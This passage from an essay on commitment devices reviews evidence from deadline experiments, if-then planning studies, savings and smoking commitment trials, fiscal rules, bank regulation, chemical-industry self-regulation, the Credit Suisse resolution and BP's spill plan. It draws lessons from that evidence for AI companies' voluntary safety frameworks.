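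An experiment on deadlines has held up less well. For *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2001), Ariely and Wertenbroch paid 60 people to find errors in three dull texts and fined them $1 for each day they were late. People with evenly spaced deadlines found 136 errors on average, those who set their own binding deadlines found 104, and those with only a final deadline found 70. The version published in 2002 became a standard reference for the idea that people can improve their work by binding themselves.

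Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, repeated the proofreading task with 124 people. The type of deadline made no clear difference to how many errors participants found, how late they were or how much they earned. The original researchers could not supply their instructions, so the replication was not exact, and fewer than half the participants finished all three texts. But the original results are also puzzling, because under the stated pay rule the average person with only a final deadline would have earned $7 and owed $12 in fines, yet Ariely recalled no problem with people losing money.

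Most people in both experiments were willing to set themselves deadlines, so people accept binding terms when the penalty for missing a deadline is a dollar or two a day. Deadlines can also do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe a trial by Nicholas Burger and others that paid people $95 for studying 75 hours in five weeks. About 40% of those with weekly targets succeeded, compared with over 60% of those without. In an earlier experiment by Hyndman and Bisin, students with strict deadlines put off the work, found it harder than they had expected, and ran out of time.

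### Plans without a penalty

Psychologists have tested plans that carry no penalty if broken. A person decides in advance that "if situation Y arises, I will do X", such as going for a run on getting home from work. *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans. On average, the plans improved results by 0.65 standard deviations, which would put the typical planner ahead of about 74% of people without a plan.

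They found evidence for two explanations, that a person who has named a situation in advance notices it more easily when it comes, and that the person then acts more automatically. *The Best Laid Plans*, a study of whether such plans suit some personalities better than others, adds that the plans speed up the response without making people want the goal more.

The average effect of 0.65 is probably larger than plans would have in ordinary use. The 94 tests involved a little over 8,000 people, or about 85 each, and researchers are less likely to publish a small study that finds nothing. A later review of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. The plans worked better when people cared about the goal, rehearsed the plan and gave it an if-then form.

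The effect was smaller still in a large field trial, reported in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2011). A company sent 3,272 employees a letter listing the times of its free flu clinics. Some letters also had a space to write a date, or a date and a time. Nobody collected these notes, so the employees faced no penalty or social pressure. Among those who got the plain letter, 33.1% were vaccinated. A prompt to write a date and time raised this by 4.2 percentage points, or about 0.1 standard deviations. A prompt to write only a date had no clear effect.

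The prompt for a date and time helped most at sites with one-day clinics, where it raised vaccination rates by about 8 to 10 percentage points. The researchers had not predicted this, so it needs confirming, but it makes sense if the plan mainly stops people from forgetting a brief opportunity.

Baskin (2018), in *Increasing influenza vaccination rates via low cost messaging interventions*, tested other changes in emails to more than 30,000 employees. Including a map to the clinics increased vaccination, but incentives and warnings about going unvaccinated did not. Baskin did not test written plans, but a map, like a written time, makes an action easier to carry out without adding a reason to do it.

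### Soft promises against hard ones

Innovations for Poverty Action's *Count on Commitment* calls a commitment hard if failure costs money, and soft if the penalty is mainly psychological, such as feeling that one has let down one's community. By this definition, Anthropic's Roadmap is a soft commitment. Anthropic's old pause commitment was hard only to the extent that breaking or rewriting it would have cost the company money.

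A trial in the Philippines comes closest to separating the effect of a plan from that of a binding promise. For *When Commitment Fails* (2016), John had 913 people draw up a savings plan with a goal, a date and regular instalments, and gave each a free account containing about $2.50. A random half could then commit to the instalments by agreeing to a penalty for falling behind. A quarter could lock their savings but didn't have to add to them, and the last quarter had only the plan.

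By their goal dates, about four months later, people with only the plan had saved an average of 27 pesos, less than a dollar. Offering a lock added 148 pesos to the average, and offering binding instalments added 429. Because everyone had a plan, the trial can't measure the effect of planning, but that effect can't have been large when people with only the plan saved so little.

Binding instalments raised the average even though most people who accepted them failed. They chose their own penalties, and 80% picked the lowest one allowed. John suggests that many misjudged their self-control and chose a penalty too weak to overcome the temptation to stop. Most either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan, which bad luck alone would be unlikely to produce.

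| Binding offer | Share who accepted | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit lost if the person still smokes (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 66% failed the test |
| Locked savings (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | About half made no deposit after the first |
| Locked savings (John) | 42% | 79% made no deposit after the first |
| Fixed instalments with a penalty (John) | 27% | 55% defaulted |

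Two other trials compared soft and hard commitments and got different results. In *Soft versus Hard Commitments* (2014), Burke, Luoto and Perez-Arce asked some savers to think about their goals and pledge to work towards them, with no restriction on withdrawals. On the first day, these people saved more than those with a restricted account or an ordinary one. After six months, they had still saved more than those with an ordinary account, but those with a restricted account had saved the most.

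In *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025) offered HIV tests to high-risk men in Malawi. An ordinary appointment more than doubled the share who got tested. Most of the men who instead staked money on getting tested lost it.

The difference may lie in the task. Getting tested takes one visit, and an appointment sets the time. Saving requires people to give up something they want week after week, long after they made the plan. This would also explain why Milkman and colleagues found the largest effect at the one-day clinics. The explanation is plausible, but five or six trials in different countries can't establish it as a rule.

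### From one person to a company

An if-then plan has the same form as a framework's if-then commitment but doesn't depend on a penalty. It helps only because the person making it has chosen a cue they will recognise and a response they can start at once.

Suppose Alder writes that it will strengthen the safeguards if Heron becomes dangerous. A manager who reads this won't know when to act or what to do first. Alder could instead write that if Heron answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, the head of safeguards will start work on a classifier the next morning. A false alarm would do little harm, so Alder doesn't need a cue that proves Heron is dangerous.

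OpenAI already has a rule like this, a 30-minute limit for checking serious monitoring alerts. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for ASL-3 was also fairly specific about the response, while staff preparing for ASL-4 had no response they believed they could carry out. This contrast fits the research on plans, but ASL-4 was also much harder to achieve, so the specific wording may not explain the difference.

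The advice to be specific therefore applies to companies too, but the measured effects don't carry over, because a person's plan works partly by making a response automatic and a company has no single memory where this could happen. The employee who sees the test result may not have read the plan or may lack the authority to act on it. Alder would have to assign the duty to someone and practise the response, and none of these trials tested how well that works.

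The trials of binding promises are even harder to apply to safety frameworks. The bank held the smokers' money and set the terms, and a test strip gave a result within 15 minutes. A company edits its own framework, so it can loosen the terms before a test, and it often can't get a clear test result. The benefits of the bank's contract are therefore weak evidence that such a framework binds anyone, but better evidence for giving an outside body, such as a regulator, control over the consequences.

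Unlike a smoker who quits, a company that keeps a safety promise can also lose customers to rivals that carry on as before. Those rivals can make the promise more expensive to keep long after it was made, and shareholders may object to the expense. None of the trials included this kind of pressure.

An organization's many members could make its promises weaker or stronger. New leaders may feel no loyalty to their predecessors' rule. But safety staff can use a framework to restrain sales staff, much as Ashraf and colleagues thought some women might use a locked account to keep money from their families. Staff can also remind one another of a promise, as Karnofsky says they did at Anthropic. Even light supervision seems to make people more willing to accept binding terms. When a bank employee would visit weekly to collect the money, 12% of smokers accepted the deposit contract, compared with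 4% when they had to go to a branch.

The findings about who accepts binding terms apply better to companies. Like John's savers, companies choose their own terms and can choose consequences too mild to matter. The savers seem to have done so because they misjudged themselves, whereas a company may not want to be bound. In either case, an outsider should expect mild terms and should not take a company's signature as a sign that it will follow through.

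Before the offer, 29% of the smokers who signed wanted to stop immediately, compared with 16% of those who declined. Similarly, a company that adopts a strict framework is probably already more cautious than its rivals, so a simple comparison between them would exaggerate the framework's effect. Giné and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing everyone who was randomly given the offer with everyone who wasn't. Researchers can't do the same for safety frameworks, because nobody has assigned them to companies at random.

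The distinction between a single act and a long sacrifice probably applies to companies too, because it depends more on the task than on who performs it. Starting work on a classifier or booking an outside tester is like keeping an appointment, so a specific plan may be enough. Holding back a finished model for three months is more like saving money or quitting smoking. A written goal or plan did little by itself in two of the three savings trials, and most of the people who risked a penalty still failed, both at saving and at quitting smoking.

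## Rules and required plans in other industries

Banks and chemical companies resemble AI developers more closely than smokers do. Governments and trade associations have imposed fixed rules on some organisations like these and asked others only to write plans, and researchers have had decades to measure the results. Because nobody assigned the rules or plans at random, each result has more than one possible explanation.

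### Limits on government borrowing

Since the late 1990s, EU governments have agreed to keep their annual deficits within 3% of GDP and their debts below 60% of GDP. A government with a larger debt has to reduce it at a set pace. Later reforms added limits on spending growth and on the deficit adjusted for booms and recessions. The European Commission proposes action against countries that break the rules, but national governments decide in the Council whether to take it. In November 2003, the Council did not adopt a Commission proposal to step up proceedings against Germany and France.

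The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares each country's figures with these four limits and ignores the exceptions that EU law allows. Between 1998 and 2021, governments complied in just over half of all cases, where a case is one limit in one country in one year. Sweden and Denmark complied at least two-thirds of the time, while France and Italy complied no more than about a third of the time.

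Governments also used the leeway they had. From 2011, the EU let countries miss the two newer limits by up to 0.5% of GDP. In the following years, the average miss among countries that broke those limits moved towards 0.5%, as if they had built the tolerance into their budgets.

Meeting the limits that were easiest to check made countries' finances look safer than they were. In 2007, more than 80% of countries met the deficit and debt limits, largely because a boom had improved their finances. Few kept their spending growth within its limit, and debts rose dramatically once the financial crisis began.

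A compliance rate doesn't show whether fiscal rules reduced borrowing, because a cautious government would have borrowed little without them. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 30 studies, Friedrich Heinemann and two colleagues found that governments with fiscal rules generally ran smaller deficits, but the evidence was weaker in studies that accounted for cautious governments being more likely to adopt rules. In a 2024 study of EU countries, López-Villavicencio found that strong rules were not necessary for better budgetary discipline.

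More rigid enforcement also draws complaints. The EU reformed its fiscal rules in 2024, and Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board warns against “mechanical” application of Stability and Growth Pact* reports that by March 2026 the board thought the Commission was giving too little weight to wider economic conditions.

### Banks that ran short of capital

The American prompt corrective action law of 1991 is closer to an if-then commitment. Critics had accused regulators of acting too late in the savings and loan crisis, so Congress told them when to act. The triggers depend on a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. If capital falls below 8% of risk-adjusted assets, the bank must produce a plan to restore it. If tangible equity, a narrower measure, falls to 2% of total assets, regulators must close the bank within 90 days unless its main regulator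 and the deposit insurer agree to an exception and record their reasons.

In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how the law worked in its first major crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below a trigger. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still short of capital or on the regulators' list of problem banks. Another 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and the remaining 30 had recovered.

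All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. The median was 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without first falling below a trigger. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but this difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

GAO's main explanation was that the triggers came too late. A bank's loans usually go bad before its capital falls, and by the time its capital falls, the bank may be beyond rescue. Regulators had often noticed the trouble, and more than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. The law allowed regulators to act sooner but didn't require it, and in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last days before the bank failed or reached a trigger.

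An earlier trigger would cause more false alarms. In GAO's model, an average bank had a 2.8% chance of failing within a year, and a bank with unusually many bad loans had a 7.8% chance. If regulators had to act against every bank with that many bad loans, they would act against about twelve banks that survived for each one that failed. That might be acceptable if they only sent in more inspectors, but not if they closed the banks.

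The regulators defended the law, telling GAO that it was not designed for such a steep downturn, in which nearly half of the banks that failed did so within two quarters of falling below a trigger. They also said that banks hold extra capital to stay well above the triggers. If so, much of the law's benefit was at banks that never got into trouble, and GAO's comparison of failed banks could not capture it. Much of a pause commitment's benefit could likewise be at developers that never have to pause, and a study of those that did would miss it.

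Later in 2011, the Federal Reserve's inspector general (2011) and two counterparts concluded that regulators had applied the law appropriately, but that the sudden downturn and the law's reliance on capital had limited its effect. Slow supervision remained a problem after that crisis. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) again found weaknesses in how regulators escalate their concerns.

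### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members must adopt. It contains more than 100 management practices but no limit on pollution. A company promises "ongoing reduction" of its waste, for example, and decides for itself how much. Each year it assesses its own progress and sends the association a report signed by its chief executive.

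*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of Chemical Manufacturers Association members with those of other chemical companies. The association required members to follow its Responsible Care code, but at that time it had never expelled one for failing to do so. Members polluted more than other companies in the same lines of business, and in the simplest comparison they also improved more slowly. Comparing each company with itself over time showed no clear effect of membership in either direction, but this test relied on the few companies that joined or left.

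Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period, so members could point to progress. But members were improving no faster than they had before the code, while other companies had sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. AI companies' safeguards have also improved since 2023, but the chemical industry's experience is a reason not to credit safety frameworks with all of that improvement.

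The comparison could still be biased against the code, because a company that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join to improve its image. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by predicting each plant's membership partly from the circumstances of its owner's other plants, such as how much of their pollution was subject to strict federal standards. Those circumstances might lead the owner to join, but they should not directly change pollution at the plant being studied.

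An early version of the analysis covered 2,735 plants and found no reliable average effect of membership on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The final version, published in 2013 with 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel three to four years of the industry's usual progress. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, the finding that the code did not reduce pollution is more secure than the finding that it increased pollution.

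These results apply to the code before 2002, when members did not need outside certification. King and Lenox contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American reactor operators. The institute had twice shown its assessments of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than the chemical association, and regulation limited competition between them. There are also few AI developers, but they compete fiercely.

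### Plans that nobody had to carry out

Responsible Care was partly a planning programme. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) notes that the programme told managers to assess the risk of accidents, write emergency plans and train their staff, but did not specify how safe a plant had to be. In the early 1990s, fourteen American states made similar demands by law, requiring plants that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and plan how to reduce the risk. The plants generally did not have to carry out the plans.

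Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in states with planning laws with plants elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. Reported toxic releases fell roughly 30% more at the plants that had to plan. The effect lasted about six years.

This is the best evidence from any industry that requiring companies to plan can change their behaviour even when no particular result is required. Planning likely worked because the review led engineers to notice waste that was cheap to prevent. That would also explain why the effect faded, since a plant can find the same savings only once. An AI company that maps its dangers for the first time may similarly find cheap precautions, such as adding a missing filter or restricting an account with too much access, but it is less likely to find that holding back its best model for six months would be cheap.

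The plants reported their own releases, however, so reported releases may have fallen more than actual ones. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on how well regulators can verify them. States that passed planning laws may also have put other pressure on polluters at the same time. Another version of that study, which used differences in when states adopted such programmes, found strong evidence that the programmes can affect pollution, which supports Bennear's result.

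Compulsory plans seem to have worked, while the chemical industry's voluntary ones did not. This may be because the state laws applied to every plant above a certain size, including those whose managers would never have volunteered, and let officials demand the plans. Companies chose to join Responsible Care, and may have wanted the credit for being members more than the review. The difference could also come from the methods, because the two groups of researchers studied different plants over different years.

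### A plan that Switzerland prepared and did not use

After the 2008 crisis, governments agreed that the world's most important banks needed plans for failing without a taxpayer rescue. In a common approach called bail-in, regulators cancel the existing shares and convert certain bonds into new ones, so that investors bear the cost of restoring the bank's capital.

Credit Suisse was the first bank of this size to need such a plan. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the Swiss regulator, FINMA, began intensive preparations in the summer of 2022, valued the bank twice for a bail-in, and went through the details with regulators abroad. By Sunday, March 19, 2023, FINMA was ready to act. Under the plan, Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with new management and core capital of about 44% of its risk-adjusted assets. That is more than four times what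 the 1991 American rules required of a "well capitalised" bank, and those rules used a looser measure of capital.

The Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by the rival bank UBS instead. The government used an emergency decree to take away the shareholders' vote on the merger. It also offered to cover up to 9 billion Swiss francs of losses, and Credit Suisse got access to large new loans from the central bank. UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August, and by then Credit Suisse had repaid the government-backed loans.

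The authorities feared that a bail-in would alarm markets already shaken by bank failures in the United States, and doubted that customers would trust Credit Suisse on its own, however much capital it had. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, also did not want Switzerland to experiment with being the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

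The Financial Stability Board concluded that the system was sound because it had given the Swiss a workable alternative. The board has a stake in that conclusion, since it wrote the international standard. But the planning clearly helped. Officials had already drafted a law for emergency loans, which the government used to support the merger, and foreign regulators knew what to expect. FINMA said it would have gone ahead with the bail-in if the merger talks had failed. Having that fallback may also have strengthened the government's position in the talks.

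The plan was much weaker as a commitment. Most investors the board interviewed had expected Switzerland to follow it. The authorities had the legal power, the money and a nearly finished set of documents, but they still chose a different course when the weekend came. An AI company's leaders could likewise prepare carefully for a pause and then decide against it, especially if no rival had ever paused in that way.

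The board also found that officials had prepared a bail-in in detail but, because of the bank's size, had not planned for selling all of it as part of the official procedure. It recommended that officials prepare several options that could be used alone or together, and practise making the decisions. OpenAI's restricted release of Astra was a middle option of this kind.

### Plans written to reassure

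In his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke called plans that were never likely to work "fantasy documents". His examples include plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, surviving a nuclear war, and cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska. Organisations had little or no experience of such events, so they based their plans on smaller events and assumed the same methods would work. Clarke argued that the plans served mainly to persuade the public and regulators that experts had the danger under control.

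The federal regulator had approved BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010. BP had planned for a leak of up to 250,000 barrels a day from an exploratory well, and claimed that its contractors had equipment to recover nearly 500,000. The plan listed walruses among the Gulf's vulnerable wildlife, although none live there, and named as an expert adviser a scientist who had died years earlier. Other large oil companies had nearly identical plans.

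The real leak was about 60,000 barrels a day, well within the amount BP said it could handle, and lasted 87 days. The government estimated that skimming ships recovered about 3% of the oil, or roughly 1,700 barrels a day, less than 0.5% of the capacity in the plan. BP also had no proven way to close a damaged well under 1,500 metres of water and had to develop the equipment during the spill.

BP's response plan listed walruses among Gulf wildlife because it was carelessly written, but carelessness doesn't explain why skimmers recovered only 3% of the oil. Skimmers collect only a small share of a large spill in open water, so a more careful plan using the same ships might have failed too. The real fault was that BP claimed a capacity it had never tested and the regulator accepted the claim. After the accident, oil companies built well-capping equipment, tested it and kept it ready, which they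 could have done earlier if anyone had asked them to demonstrate the plan.

Anthropic at least avoided this fault by leaving its higher safety levels undefined. Openly leaving them undefined is less reassuring than giving a detailed plan, but it is more useful to a regulator.

### Which conditions AI frameworks meet

The table compares the cases on three conditions that might explain their results.

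| Case | Could outsiders see the trigger? | Who could enforce it? | Was the target within reach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU borrowing limits | Yes, but some figures misled in booms | Other governments | Usually | Compliance in about half of cases |
| Prompt corrective action | Yes, but late | Bank regulators | Often not by that stage | 30 of 569 banks recovered |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | No | Only the industry itself | Yes, because companies set their own | No faster progress than non-members |
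| State planning laws | Yes, since a plan existed or it didn't | The state, but only for the plan | Yes | About 30% lower releases, for about six years |
| Credit Suisse's plan | Partly | The Swiss authorities | Yes | They chose a merger |
| BP's spill plan | Yes | A regulator that didn't test it | No | Ships skimmed about 3% of the oil |

No single condition separates the successes from the failures. An outside enforcer seems necessary for costly duties, but bank regulators had the power to act early and often didn't use it. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside pressure, impartial checks and a way to revise the rules as features of voluntary programmes that work. AI frameworks already have ample provision for revising their rules.

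The AI frameworks do worse on triggers, the conditions that require a company to act. A bank reports a numerical capital ratio every quarter, but an AI company has to judge from mixed evidence whether its model could help a novice make a weapon. A company can partly make up for this by treating an unclear result as positive, as Anthropic did in biology. Google DeepMind's alert levels resemble the earlier trigger that GAO wanted for banks. But many of the frameworks' rules apply only when a model is released, which is too late to prevent an accident during testing like the Hugging Face break-in.

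The EU's AI Office is the closest equivalent of a bank regulator on enforcement, since California can enforce only what companies write for themselves. METR fits King and Lenox's description of an "informed outsider", but it can't impose penalties.

Some targets, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, have proved achievable. Preventing state-backed theft of model weights is more like containing the Gulf spill, which oil companies had plans for but were not equipped to do. A regulator that required a plan to prevent such theft would probably get one that the company couldn't carry out, unless it also required the company to demonstrate that its protections worked.

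AI companies seldom write about rehearsal, though NVIDIA promises regular drills. They pay outsiders to test their safeguards by attacking them. But the outcome of the Credit Suisse case depended on a decision that officials had to make in a weekend, and AI companies have published little about practising such decisions. Alder could practise one without waiting for a dangerous model. On a Friday afternoon, an outside organiser could give its staff a convincing but invented report that Heron, already on sale, had crossed a threshold. The organiser would then time how long staff took to reach someone with the authority to withdraw the model, check whether the partners that host it could switch it off, and record every reason managers gave for delaying.
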